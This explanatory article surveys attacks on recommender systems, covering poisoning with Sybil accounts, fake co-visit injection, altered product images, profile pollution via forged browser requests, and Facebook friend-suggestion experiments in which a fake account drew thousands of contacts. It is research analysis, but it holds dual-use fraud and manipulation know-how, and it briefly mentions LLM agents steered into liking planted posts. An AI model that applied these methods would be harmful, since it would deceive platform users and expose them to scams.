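# Attacks on recommender systems that work through users' own choices

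## How a recommendation becomes a harmful connection

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, posts or people to show each user, usually by scoring and ranking candidates. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, music and video services use them to choose what plays next, and social networks use them to fill feeds and suggest new friends. Because recommenders affect what and whom users come across, people with something to sell, spread or steal have reason to tamper with them.

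Much of the research on tampering with recommender systems deals with attackers who write false records into a system or disguise what they feed it. In a user-mediated attack, the attacker influences what the recommender shows, and a genuine user then freely acts on the suggestion and makes the harmful connection. A connection is any recorded tie that a user creates, including a friendship, a follow or a like.

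### How a recommender picks what to show

Platforms cannot score every post for every user, so they select posts in stages. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the version released in 2025 fits together. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Machine-learning models score each candidate by predicting how the user will engage with it. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a final step mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

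In the notes to a newer version of the code, from May 2026, X gives the scoring rule outright. A model estimates the probability of each thing the user might do with a post: like it, reply to it, follow its author, mute the author, report it and so on. The score is a weighted sum of those estimates:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and shares carry positive weights, blocks and reports negative ones. The software sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top few. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a follow 10 and a block −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 0.5% of a follow and 0.1% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10. Another post with a 6% chance of a like, 2% of a follow and the same risk of a block scores 0.06 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.21, so it ranks higher. The weights strongly affect the ranking, but outsiders mostly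 lack this kind of detail. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the public code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X did not include.

An attacker with no followers needs to get a post among those X shows users from accounts they don't follow. To find such posts for a user, X's software converts the user's history and each post into embeddings, which are lists of numbers designed to be closer together when the post is a better match for the user. It then retrieves the posts whose embeddings are closest to the user's. A new account's post can be retrieved this way if it resembles what the user already engages with.

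### Suggesting people

A link recommender suggests new connections between accounts, as "People You May Know" does on Facebook. It treats the network as a graph, with accounts as nodes and connections as lines between them, and predicts which missing lines users would add if they were suggested. Shared friends are the most familiar clue. If two people have 12 friends in common out of 60 between them, the overlap is 0.2. If they have 1 in common out of 200, it is 0.005, and they are much less likely to know each other.

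Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* card, last updated in December 2024, describes a live system of this sort. The system gathers profiles, such as friends of friends and members of the same groups, scores each one by how likely the viewer is to engage with it, filters out profiles that may break the rules, and puts the highest-scoring ones first. The signals listed on the card include the ratio of mutual friends to total friends and whether the suggested person has uploaded the viewer's contact details. The system separately predicts whether the viewer will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept it.

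A link recommender can also be built on a graph neural network, a model that represents each node of a network by combining its features with those of its neighbours. This step is called message passing. After one round, an account's representation reflects its friends, and after two rounds, it also reflects its friends' friends. A link predictor compares the representations of two accounts and predicts a tie if they match well. A node classifier uses the representation to label an account, for example as a "health worker". Suppose a simplified model uses one feature, the share of an account's posts that concern medicine, and averages it over the account and its friends. An account at 0.9 with friends at 0.8 and 0.7 gets an average of 0.8. Adding a friend who never mentions medicine lowers the average to 0.6. If the classifier requires at least 0.7, the account loses its label, although its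 owner changed nothing except one friendship. Real models learn how to weight and transform the features, so the calculation is more complicated, but they have the same weakness. *LiSA* (Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka, 2025) starts from this weakness, that tampering in one part of a graph can spread along its ties and spoil results elsewhere.

### What a click leaves behind

A user's response goes back into the system as data. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a card updated in June 2026, lists the data used to predict whether somebody will like a post, including the likes that person gave to posts on a topic in the last 30 days and to the post's creator in the past three months. For shares, the system goes back 180 days. A like given today can therefore affect the feed weeks later.

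Commercial systems are too complicated and too secret for outsiders to compute the size of that effect. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) uses a simpler rule, adapted from a simulated social network. A post's score is its similarity to the user's profile, multiplied by one plus its average similarity to the posts the user recently liked. A post with a similarity of 0.6 to the profile and an average similarity of 0.2 to the recent likes scores 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. If the user then likes several posts of the same kind and the average rises to 0.7, the same post scores 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02.

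Clicking on a friend suggestion can affect other users too. Each new friend gives an account mutual friends with people its owner has never met, and Meta's card also lists as a signal how many of an account's friend requests other people have accepted. The card doesn't include the signals' weights or whether each one raises or lowers the chance of a suggestion. But Meta probably suggests an account with fifty real friends in a hospital to the hospital's other staff more readily than an account with none.

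### One fake account, three kinds of attack

For example, a scammer might use a fake account that poses as a nurse to befriend 10,000 real nurses in one city, planning to offer them a fraudulent investment later.

The operator could try data poisoning, which means adding or altering data that a system learns from so that its later outputs change. He registers a few hundred more fake accounts (known as Sybil accounts when one party controls them all), gives them the interests of nurses and has them all befriend the fake nurse. When the platform next trains its model, the recommender learns from these connections and starts to suggest the fake nurse to people with similar interests. The operator's own accounts created every harmful record. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case, in which an attacker controls a set of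 malicious users whose interactions enter the training data. The attacker may aim to promote or demote particular items, or to make everybody's recommendations worse. According to *IndirectAD* (2025), which proposes a method that needs fewer fake users, attackers typically need them to number more than 1% of a platform's user base. On a network of five million people, that means more than 50,000 registrations.

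In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to an already trained model so that it produces a wrong output, without changing the training data. Here the operator slightly changes the fake profile's photograph or wording until the model scores it as a close match for hospital staff, or until a filter for fake accounts lets it through. The harmful record is the doctored profile, and again the attacker made it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, lists evasion and data poisoning as separate classes of attack.

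In the user-mediated version, the operator gets the recommender, by whatever means, to show the fake nurse to real nurses, who then send the friend requests themselves. The resulting records are harmful but accurate, because the nurses did choose to send the requests. Software that looks for forged interactions therefore finds none at this step. Irani, Balduzzi and colleagues, in *Reverse Social Engineering Attacks in Online Social Networks*, give a psychological reason why an attacker might prefer this method. Internet users have grown wary of unsolicited requests, but someone who makes first contact has less reason to suspect the person who answers.

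An attack is user-mediated only if the user chose to take the recorded action. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes "profile pollution", in which an attacker contaminates the rating behaviour of normal users to change what the system recommends to them. If the attacker inserts a rating that the user never chose to give, the attack falls outside the user-mediated class, even though the rating is in a genuine user's history.

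Research on graph neural networks often leaves out the user's decision to accept a connection. Work on node injection attacks, in which an attacker adds fake nodes to a network, assumes that the attacker can link those nodes directly to the targets. This is reasonable for fake papers that cite real ones, since citing a paper doesn't require its author's consent. On a social network, however, the target may decline the connection, and Zhang and colleagues argue that tests that let the attacker link freely can overestimate what such attacks achieve.

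### A label of convenience

Attacks that depend on the user's own choice have no common name in the literature. Irani and colleagues use the term "reverse social engineering" because the victim contacts the attacker. Potharaju, Carbunar and Nita-Rotaru (2011) call a related attack the "3-clique attack" in *3-Clique Attacks in Online Social Networks*. Zhang and colleagues call theirs a "subgraph injection attack" because the attacker adds a small cluster of fake nodes. Xing and colleagues use the term "multi-stage poisoning", and Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "collaborative-reflection hijacking" in *VirusCascade*.

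"User-mediated" is a convenient label for the step these attacks share, though it fits some of them better than others. Xing and colleagues put an LLM agent in the user's place. The agent is a program that uses a large language model to read content and act for the user, for example by liking posts. Hao and colleagues study a recommender that represents its users with such agents. It is debatable whether a program "chooses" to like a post as a person does, but this makes little difference to how the attacks work, because the like enters the user's history either way.

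The boundary with data poisoning is also untidy. An attacker can't influence a recommender from nowhere. He has to place something in the system: an account, a post, or something as slight as a lookup. Irani and colleagues report that Facebook, at the time of their study, treated a search for somebody's e-mail address as a sign that the two people knew each other, so that the search alone could put the searcher among the target's friend suggestions. A lookup of that kind is data from which the system draws a conclusion, and planting it to change the output is hard to tell apart from poisoning. (Contact uploads remain on Meta's list of signals for friend suggestions. That doesn't mean the old trick still works.)

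The overlap with data poisoning grows once people respond. When a real nurse befriends the fake one, the friendship becomes data for the next round of suggestions. It influences them as the poisoner's Sybil accounts did, but a real person created it. An attack can therefore be both user-mediated and a poisoning attack. The difference is that a user-mediated attack succeeds only if a genuine user makes the connection, while a textbook poisoning attack succeeds once the recommendation changes.

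### Exposure, acceptance and consequence

Between the attacker's preparations and any harm there is a chain with three links. Exposure is the share of targeted users to whom the recommender shows the attacker's account or content. Acceptance is the share of exposed users who make the suggested connection. Consequence is the harm that follows once the connection exists, such as fraud, a misclassified account or a changed feed. The first two give a simple estimate:

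expected harmful connections = targeted users × exposure × acceptance

Suppose the recommender shows the fake nurse's profile to half of the 10,000 targeted nurses, and 1% of those who see it send a request. The attacker then gains 10,000 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 50 connections. Because the terms multiply, the attacker gains nothing if the platform never shows the profile or if nobody who sees it sends a request. The platform could also halve the number of connections by halving exposure, even if users were no more careful.

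The estimate covers a single round. If the first 50 friendships lead the recommender to rank the account higher, its exposure will increase in the next round, and the total over several months may be well above 50. Exposure and acceptance are also not independent. A link recommender that ranks profiles by how likely the viewer is to send a request will tend to show the fake nurse to the people most inclined to befriend her, so their acceptance rate may not apply to other users.

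Exposure is also hard to observe. Hao and colleagues measure it as the share of genuine users whose top-K list, the K highest-ranked items, contains the attacker's item. This is easy to count in a simulation, but it includes people who never scroll far enough to see the item. On a live platform, an outside researcher usually sees only the requests that arrive. If 10,000 targets send 50 requests, the rate is 0.5%, which could mean 50% exposure and 1% acceptance, or 5% exposure and 10% acceptance. The profile is ten times as persuasive in the second case, but a researcher would need the platform's own logs to distinguish the two.

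The formula leaves out consequences because they depend on what the attacker does next and how people react. When a fake nurse gains 50 friends, nobody has lost money yet. If one in ten of those friends later falls for the investment offer, the operator has five victims. If they all ignore it, he has none, even though the first half of his plan, making the connections, succeeded.

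## Classic poisoning and evasion: fake co-visits and altered product images

In the older attacks on recommender systems, the attacker carries out every step himself. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) tried one such attack on five live websites in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. The attack targets the lists that shops and video sites label "People who viewed this also viewed".

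### How many fake visits change a list

A site that builds such a list counts co-visits. Two items are co-visited when the same person looks at both, for instance by watching one YouTube video after another in the same browser session. The site then divides the count by a function of the two items' popularity, so that bestsellers don't fill every list:

similarity of A and B = co-visits of A and B ÷ (views of A × views of B)

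YouTube described this version in 2010. Amazon's 2003 version divides by the square root of the product instead. When someone opens the page for item A, the site ranks the other items by their similarity to A and shows the top few.

Take a camping shop that shows three suggestions on the page for a tent. The tent's own views enter every score equally, so dividing the co-visits by the other item's views gives the same order. With invented numbers:

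| Item | Views | Co-visits with the tent | Score and rank before | Score and rank after 100 fake co-visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping bag | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 (1st) | 0.30 (1st) |
| Stove | 800 | 200 | 0.25 (2nd) | 0.25 (2nd) |
| Head torch | 1,500 | 300 | 0.20 (3rd) | 0.20 (4th) |
| Folding chair | 1,000 | 150 | 0.15 (4th) | 0.15 (5th) |
| Attacker's lantern | 400 | 20 | 0.05 (5th) | 120 ÷ 500 = 0.24 (3rd) |

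Each fake co-visit adds one to both the lantern's co-visits and its views, so after m fake co-visits its score is (20 + m) ÷ (400 + m). The lantern passes the head torch at m = 76, the stove at m = 107 and the sleeping bag at m = 143. Under Amazon's square-root rule, it would need 146 fake co-visits just to enter the top three.

The formula is easy to exploit for items with few views. A brand-new lantern whose only view was faked together with a view of the tent would score 1 ÷ 1 = 1 and go to the top. YouTube's system therefore excluded items whose views fell below a threshold. If the shop requires 500 views, the lantern in the table needs 100 fake co-visits, although 76 would otherwise be enough to beat the head torch.

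An attacker can also use fake co-visits to demote a rival's item. He can't delete genuine co-visits, so he has to lift other items above it. Pushing the head torch out of the top three takes 63 fake co-visits between the tent and the folding chair. Pushing out the sleeping bag takes 488, because the stove, the head torch and the chair must all overtake it. Yang and colleagues also found that demotion was harder than promotion on YouTube, for the same reason.

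### What happened on five live websites

Yang and colleagues study how an attacker should divide a limited number of fake visits among pages. A popular page brings a bigger audience, but getting into its recommendations usually takes more fake visits. How well the attacker can choose depends on what he knows. An insider who can see the co-visit counts and the popularity threshold can calculate exactly how many visits each page requires. On YouTube, which displayed view counts, an outsider had to estimate the rest from the public recommendation lists. On eBay and Amazon, he had to estimate the view counts as well. In a simulation with 100,000 items and 5,000 fake co-visits, an attacker who saw only the lists still achieved almost a third of the insider's effect.

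The live tests covered YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site, the researchers picked 20 items to promote and 20 to demote, and ran their software for three weeks. The attack worked best on YouTube, where more than half of the attempts succeeded and the average promoted video appeared in the lists beside more than 200 other videos. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared beside more than 20 others. On LinkedIn, where the items were people, the attack added a promoted person to about 15 more lists.

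These results need some care. The 200 or so YouTube videos had more than 600,000 views between them, but those are views they had already collected, so nobody knows how many people saw the promoted video next to them. On Amazon, a list based on purchases replaced the list based on views once an item sold more than about five times in a certain period. The researchers dropped items whose list changed in this way, so the Amazon results cover only slow sellers. (Purchases are also a decent defence, since faking them costs real money.)

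The experiment is also nearly a decade old. By then, Google had published a deep neural network recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues left open whether their attack would work on it. They also proposed that sites show view counts as ranges instead of exact numbers. In their simulation, ranges 2,000 views wide cut the attack's effect by about 40%. The study is good evidence that real sites once relied too readily on visits, but not of how those sites would respond today.

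### Altered product images

Counting visits doesn't help with a product that nobody has visited yet. Researchers call this the cold-start problem, and one solution is to judge a new product by its picture. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, showed that a dishonest merchant could exploit this with an evasion attack that alters the picture.

One of the three image-based recommenders attacked uses a neural network to turn each item's picture into an embedding. It also holds an embedding for each user, and it scores an item by taking the dot product of the two, which means multiplying their numbers pair by pair and adding the results. Suppose a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.2) and that of a new sandal's picture is (0.1, 0.8), both invented for this example. The score is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If the merchant alters the pixels so that the network produces (0.7, 0.6) instead, the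 score rises to 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75.

The merchant doesn't have to wait for the platform to retrain anything, because the attack changes only the picture and leaves the user's numbers and the neural network as they were. In their test, Liu and Larson kept 1,000 new items out of the training data and added them only when the system ranked its candidates. Fake co-visits, by contrast, work only after the site has counted them, and Yang and colleagues observed a delay of 24 to 48 hours before the lists changed.

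Liu and Larson tried three attackers, each less well informed than the last:

- An insider knows every user's numbers and adjusts the pixels to raise the score across all users.
- An expert knows only the neural network, which is often a publicly available one, and adjusts the pixels until the network sees the new product as similar to a popular one.
- An ordinary merchant knows nothing about the system. He pastes a picture of a popular product next to his own, in this case a pair of Levi's 501 jeans beside some shoes, with a caption about matching them.

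They measured success by the usual metric in this research, the hit ratio at K (or hit rate), which is the share of users whose top-K list contains the item.

On data from Amazon's men's clothing section, with 34,244 users, an unaltered new item reached the top five for 35 users on average, a hit ratio of about 0.1%. After the insider's attack, it reached the top five for more than 20,000 users, nearly 60%. That is an upper limit, and Liu and Larson call the insider scenario "not particularly realistic". The pasted jeans are more worrying in practice. They required no technical knowledge, and against the recommender described above they got a new item into the top five for 582 users, about 1.7%.

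The two weaker attacks did less well on data from Tradesy, a site for second-hand clothes. Against a recommender that only compares pictures, they lowered the average score of the new items. Liu and Larson attribute part of the difference to the popular item they imitated there, a grey coat that the recommenders didn't rank highly. So the attack depends on choosing the right product to copy.

This attack is hard to defend against. Compressing the images or training the recommender on deliberately perturbed data didn't remove the danger. Banning pictures like one of shoes with matching jeans is also hard, because honest shops often publish them. Later work uses the same idea with different methods. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) uses an image-generation technique to make the altered pictures, and *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines altered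 pictures with fake user interactions.

### Actions the user never took

Profile pollution is the classic attack most similar to a user-mediated one. It makes a genuine user's account record actions that the user never chose. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) demonstrated it on YouTube, Google search and Amazon in *Take This Personally*.

The attack used a web page that the attacker controlled. When someone visited the page, it made their browser send requests to another service in the background, a technique called cross-site request forgery. If the visitor was logged in to YouTube, YouTube recorded that they had watched certain videos they had never seen. To promote a video, the attacker chose videos that YouTube associated with it, so that YouTube would recommend it next.

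This worked every time on new accounts with no history. The researchers promoted videos from 100 existing channels, and for each channel, a promoted video appeared beside all 114 test videos they opened. They also promoted a video of their own that YouTube had no reason to recommend. Having about 65 volunteers watch it along with another video was enough to link the two.

Real accounts were harder to manipulate. The researchers polluted the accounts of 22 volunteers, who then watched three videos of their choice and reported what YouTube recommended alongside them. For 14 volunteers, or 64%, at least one promoted video appeared each time. People with longer viewing histories seemed better protected, presumably because a few false entries matter less among thousands of real ones. But only ten volunteers shared their histories, and one who had watched almost 3,500 videos still saw a promoted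 video almost 80% of the time.

For Google, the false entries were search terms. Recent searches had a strong but brief influence on results. Of 846 sites on the first page of results but not at the top, the attack moved 371 (44%) higher. It also brought 358 of 1,290 sites from the second or third page onto the first. When the improvement had to survive 20 unrelated searches, the attack succeeded with only 17% of the first-page sites and fewer than 1% of those further back.

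Most newer research takes the break-in as given and studies which false entries do the most damage. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, study systems that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Their attack replaces a few items in the user's history with similar-looking substitutes. This is evasion, because it changes the trained model's input but not the model itself. The attack in *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) alters histories that the model will learn from, which is poisoning. Du and Zhang (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, estimate how each false entry would change the trained model, since retraining it for every candidate would take too long. "Profile pollution" therefore describes whose record the attacker falsifies,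 and the same false entry can work as evasion at first and as poisoning after the next training run.

A platform can in principle stop forged requests like those sent to YouTube by checking that requests come from its own pages, but that check won't stop someone who sincerely clicks "follow".

### Poisoning with fewer accounts

Poisoning usually needs many fake accounts, which is the common objection to it as a practical threat. Earlier methods typically required 1% of users to be fake. *IndirectAD* is designed to need fewer by promoting a second product, called the trigger item.

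Suppose an attacker wants a recommender to suggest an obscure book on tax avoidance to people who read crime novels. Few of them would come across it on their own, so promoting it directly takes many fake accounts. Instead, he picks a crime novel that the recommender could easily be persuaded to suggest to this group. His fake accounts interact with both books, and with others chosen to strengthen the effect. The recommender learns to suggest the novel to the group and to associate the tax book with the novel, so the tax book also moves up in the group's recommendations. To choose the novel, the attacker needs his own model, trained on whatever data from the platform is public.

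The method used fake accounts equal to 0.1% or 0.05% of the user base. On a network of five million people, 0.05% is 2,500 accounts, compared with 50,000 at 1%. In the main test, on Amazon book data with one common type of recommender, 0.1% fake accounts raised the hit ratio at 20 from zero to 1.14%, while an older attack with the same number of accounts left it at zero. With 0.05%, the new attack reached 0.38%.

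Those percentages represent small numbers of accounts and people. The book data included about 22,000 users, but the researchers set half of them aside when they designed the attack and calculated the number of fake accounts from the other half. So 0.1% came to ten fake accounts and 0.05% to five. The attack targeted a group of users with similar tastes, and every hit ratio reported for that main test is a whole multiple of 1/1,050. This suggests that the group had about 1,050 members, so that 1.14% would mean 12 people and 0.38% would mean four.

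The film data raise another doubt, because one recommender's hit ratio for the target without any attack was 5.36% in one set of results and 5.82% in the other. The 0.05% attack raised it from 5.82% to 6.20%, which is less than the difference between the two unattacked figures. The book results show that a trigger item can help where direct promotion fails, but not that a few thousand accounts would be enough on a platform with millions of users. *IndirectAD* doesn't claim this either, since its tests used public datasets and didn't include bot detection or the cost of registering accounts.

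It is also unclear whether a platform could spot the fake accounts. An existing detector scored an AUC of at most 0.22, where 1 means that it ranks every fake account as more suspicious than every real one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score so far below 0.5 means that the detector consistently rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than the real ones, so a platform that noticed this could reverse the ranking and get at least 0.78. A simpler detector, which looks at how often pairs of items occur together, scored 0.72 in one test where every fake account linked the trigger and the target. When only 30% of the accounts did so, the detector's score fell to 0.61, but the hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

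### Poisoning a model the attacker can't see

Fake accounts that an attacker tunes on his own model may work less well on the platform's model. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*. They used an earlier attack to promote five films and measured how often the films reached users' top ten. Compared with no attack, this hit ratio rose by 32% on the type of model for which the accounts had been tuned, but by only 16%, 18% and 22% on three other types.

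Their remedy is to prepare the fake accounts for a model on which they work badly. First, the attacker trains his own model on the real and fake data together. He then nudges the model's internal settings slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, and revises the fake accounts so that they work even on this less favourable version. He repeats these steps many times. In shorthand, the method looks for

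the fake accounts that minimise [the largest attack loss within a small distance of the attacker's model]

where the attack loss is a number that falls as the promoted item ranks higher.

Xie and colleagues report that this made attacks transfer significantly better on three real-world datasets. Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They reason that an attack tuned to the worst possible model should do at least as well on the average one. This is reasonable if the attacker has found the worst model, but the method searches only small variations of the attacker's own model, and a platform may use a very different one. The experiments therefore show an improvement for the models tested but don't guarantee one for others.

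It's also unclear how serious the original problem is. *IndirectAD* tuned its fake accounts on one type of model and reported no significant loss on two others. On the book data, the hit ratio fell from 1.14% to 0.76% on both, but with 0.05% fake accounts the attack did better on one of them than on the original model. With so few users affected, these differences could easily be noise.

### A hit before anyone clicks

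All these experiments count an attack as successful if the item appears. *IndirectAD* counts appearances in the top 20, Xie and colleagues in the top ten, and Liu and Larson in the top five. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020), another attack using product images, also uses the hit ratio. *Potent but Stealthy* calls its measure the "exposure ratio", which describes it more accurately. Yang and colleagues counted how many pages an item appeared beside, and Xing, Meng and colleagues counted how often promoted videos were suggested. Their 22 volunteers reported what YouTube showed them, but the 64% success rate doesn't depend on whether any of them clicked on the promoted videos.

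Counting how often a product appears in recommendations makes sense if the aim is to corrupt a list, and researchers can do it with old data, without recruiting anybody. Sellers also care about appearances, since a product that nobody sees won't sell. But the hit ratio doesn't measure purchases, and a ratio of 2% could lead to many or none.

Even as a measure of exposure, the hit ratio can overstate an attack's effect. Liu and Larson added each new item to every user's candidates and then measured how high it ranked. They did so because platforms give new products a chance to be seen, but a real platform might make a new sandal a candidate for only a small fraction of its customers. If 5% of users had the sandal among their candidates and the attack put it in the top five for 60% of those, the hit ratio across all users would be 3%.

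Altering a product's image to raise its ranking may also make the product less appealing. In Liu and Larson's stronger attacks, the alteration is visible and the picture can look poor. They acknowledge that this might affect clicks, and report further tests in which weaker, less noticeable alterations also raised the ranking. But those tests still measure only the ranking. A grainy photograph could put the product in front of thousands more customers and deter most of them from buying it, and the hit ratio would reflect only the added exposure.

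## Facebook friend suggestions: victims who contacted the attacker

One group of researchers learned by accident how people respond to a manipulated friend suggestion. For an earlier study, they had registered one Facebook account and used it to look up many e-mail addresses. Facebook treated the lookups as a sign of acquaintance and suggested the account to the owners of the addresses. The account then received thousands of messages and friend requests. Irani and colleagues described the episode at a security conference in Amsterdam in July 2011, along with deliberate experiments on Facebook and two other sites.

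### Bait that the platform delivers

In reverse social engineering, an attacker leaves bait and waits for the victim to contact him, rather than contacting the victim to ask for something such as a password. Irani and colleagues give an example from the telephone era, in which an attacker e-mails employees in the name of the system administrator, gives them a number to call if they have problems, and waits for them to ring.

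Irani and colleagues sort these attacks in two ways. A targeted attack is aimed at particular people, so the attacker must already know something about them, such as an e-mail address, while an untargeted attack aims to reach as many people as possible. In a direct attack, the target sees what the attacker did, such as a message posted on a forum. In a mediated attack, an intermediary picks up the bait and passes it on, often in another form. On Facebook, the bait was a lookup, and the target saw only a friend suggestion from Facebook.

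("Mediated" here refers to the platform that passes on the bait. In "user-mediated attack", it refers to the user who makes the connection.)

The researchers tested a different combination on each of three sites:

| Site | What the fake account did | What the user saw | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Looked up the user's e-mail address | A friend suggestion | Targeted, mediated |
| Badoo, a dating site | Filled in a profile and waited | The profile among other people of that age and area | Untargeted, mediated |
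| Friendster, a social network | Visited the user's profile | A notice of the visit | Targeted, direct |

Only the Facebook attack caused a recommender to make a false inference. Badoo matched people on what they had entered in their profiles, and Friendster reported a real visit.

### 17,000 strangers

The accidental experiment ran from July 2009 to about April 2010. The account had looked up more than 500,000 addresses, and over 17,000 people contacted it within nine months. Irani and colleagues report a rate of 3.3%, or 0.37% a month.

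The account received an average of 45 friend requests a day for the first two months. Then the researchers started accepting them, and requests averaged 75 a day over the next six months. Irani and colleagues attribute the rise to the account looking more reputable once it had many friends, and to Facebook now also suggesting it to people who shared a friend with it. The total might have been higher if the account had not eventually reached Facebook's limits on friends and pending requests.

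The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no second account that left its requests unanswered, so they couldn't measure how much of the increase came from accepting requests. Facebook was also growing quickly at the time, and any further lookups during those months would have brought in more requests.

The cascade also makes the 3.3% hard to interpret. Some of the 17,000 people had presumably never been on the list of addresses and came across the account through a friend who had already accepted it. They count among the people who responded but not among the people targeted. The first two months give a better idea of what the lookups did alone. At 45 requests a day, about 1,350 people a month got in touch, or roughly 0.27% of 500,000. At 75 a day, the figure is 0.45%. (This assumes that the researchers had made most of the lookups by then.)

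### Five fake people

For the controlled experiment, the researchers created five Facebook profiles and looked up the addresses of 50,000 randomly chosen users for each one. Facebook had by then limited the number of addresses per query, on the advice of the earlier study, but the researchers got around the limit by splitting the list into smaller batches.

The first profile was of a 23-year-old woman in New York with an attractive photograph. Each of the others differed in one characteristic, so it can be compared with the first on that characteristic alone. In the second she lived in Paris, in the third she was 35, and in the fourth she had a cartoon instead of a photograph. The fifth was of a man, also with an attractive photograph.

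Over one month, the most successful profile received friend requests from 0.35% of its targets, or about 175 people. The least successful received them from 0.05%, or about 25. The two profiles of 23-year-old women with real photographs did best, and listing New York or Paris made no difference. The cartoon profile did worst, and the man's profile did only slightly better.

With 50,000 targets per profile, the gap between 175 and 25 is far too big to be chance, but its cause is less certain. Each profile had only one photograph, so the man's poor result could be due to that picture as much as to his sex. Repeating the test with ten photographs of men and ten of women would have settled this.

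Irani and colleagues found that young, single users who had stated an interest in women were the easiest to attract, while the male profile drew relatively more people interested in men. In their chart, people over 40 made up a larger share of requests to the cartoon profile than to any other, and the researchers conclude that an attacker could tune a profile to a particular group. But the cartoon received only about 25 requests, so it may not have attracted more people over 40 than the other profiles did. If 30% of its requests came from that age group, that would be about eight people, while 5% of the most popular profile's 175 requests would be about nine.

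Besides sending a friend request, some users recommended the fake account to their own friends, which Irani and colleagues take as a sign of considerable trust. These recommendations also publicized the account without depending on Facebook's software.

The 0.35% rate is far below what an attacker can expect from simply sending friend requests. Irani and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by the security company Sophos in which 41% of Facebook users responded to a request from a random person. But a suggestion, unlike a friend request, reaches only the people who log in and notice it. The fake profile was the most highly recommended one in the researchers' tests, so many people may have seen it, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the 50,000 did. If half of them did, the best profile persuaded 0.7% of those who saw it.

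The attacker's main advantage is that he sends no friend requests, so a platform that looks for accounts pestering strangers won't detect him. Because the resulting friendships are real, Irani and colleagues argue that the Sybil detection methods available at the time would miss him too. The attack also takes little effort to repeat. One account and a list of addresses brought in 17,000 people, although the monthly rate was well under 1%.

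The experiments ended once the victim and the attacker were connected as friends. Irani and colleagues list phishing, blackmail and identity theft as possible next steps, but they didn't try any of these. The connection itself already does some harm, because a new friend could typically see everything on a victim's profile. They also didn't test whether people who make first contact are easier to defraud afterwards, as the theory of reverse social engineering predicts.

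### Badoo and Friendster

On Badoo, the researchers created the same five characters, with London in place of New York, and waited for visitors. The two most popular profiles were again the 23-year-old women with real photographs. Each received more than 2,500 visitors in about twelve weeks, and more than half of those visitors sent a message. The average across all five profiles was 44% of visitors. Badoo removed the cartoon profile from its search results because it didn't show a real person, but by then the profile had received 451 visits and 383 messages.

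These percentages are much higher than Facebook's because they count only people who had already seen the profile in a list on the dating site and clicked on it. There is no rate for those earlier steps, since any of Badoo's 73 million users could have come across the profiles. Almost all the messages came from people in the same country as the profile, and most of the senders were in its age group. On Facebook, neither location nor age made the same difference.

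On Friendster, each fake profile visited 8,400 users, and the site told them about the visit. Each month, between 0.25% and 1.2% of these users, or about 21 to 101 people, viewed the fake profile in return. Few then sent a friend request. The researchers' chart shows at most 18 requests for any profile over eleven weeks.

### Did the suggestion supply an excuse?

Irani and colleagues argue that, besides an attractive photograph, people need a reason to approach a stranger, which they call a pretext. Facebook's friend suggestion provides one, because people can say the site suggested the connection. On a dating site, living nearby or being the same age is reason enough. A notice that somebody looked at your profile may make you curious, but it gives you little to say, which would explain why Friendster's users looked at the attacker's profile and then left.

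The messages that the profiles received support this. About 10% of those on Facebook mentioned the recommendation, in phrases such as "suggest you as" (the software had cut words to their stems before counting them). On Badoo, by contrast, the most common three-word phrase was "how are you", which appeared more than 700 times.

The 10% is weak evidence and can't settle whether Facebook's suggestions led people to make contact. No Facebook profile received more than about 40 messages in the month, so the five together received at most about 200, and the recommendation came up in about 20 or fewer. Over 94% of the messages arrived after the friend request, when the writer had already decided to make contact. Someone attracted by a photograph may well prefer to write that Facebook suggested her. The suggestion may also have swayed many people who never mentioned it, since most of those who clicked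 "add friend" wrote nothing.

The comparison with Friendster looks stronger partly because each Facebook profile had 50,000 targets and each Friendster profile had 8,400. On Friendster, eighteen requests in eleven weeks is about seven a month, or 0.08% of the people visited per month. This is about a quarter of the highest rate on Facebook but above the lowest.

Irani and colleagues also say that the share of Friendster users who looked at the profiles was consistent with their results elsewhere, so the difference must have arisen later, when people decided whether to make contact. But they had no comparable figure for visits on Facebook or Badoo. Facebook didn't tell account holders who had visited them, as the researchers point out, and Badoo had no fixed number of targets from which to calculate a share. Facebook's users may have been more willing to befriend a stranger whose profile they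 had opened, or many more of them may have opened it.

The sites also differed in other ways. Facebook had about 500 million users and was the second most visited site on the web, while Friendster had 8.2 million and ranked 643rd. Many of the Friendster accounts may have belonged to people who rarely logged in. The experiment also had no comparison group of Facebook users who saw the same profile without the suggestion.

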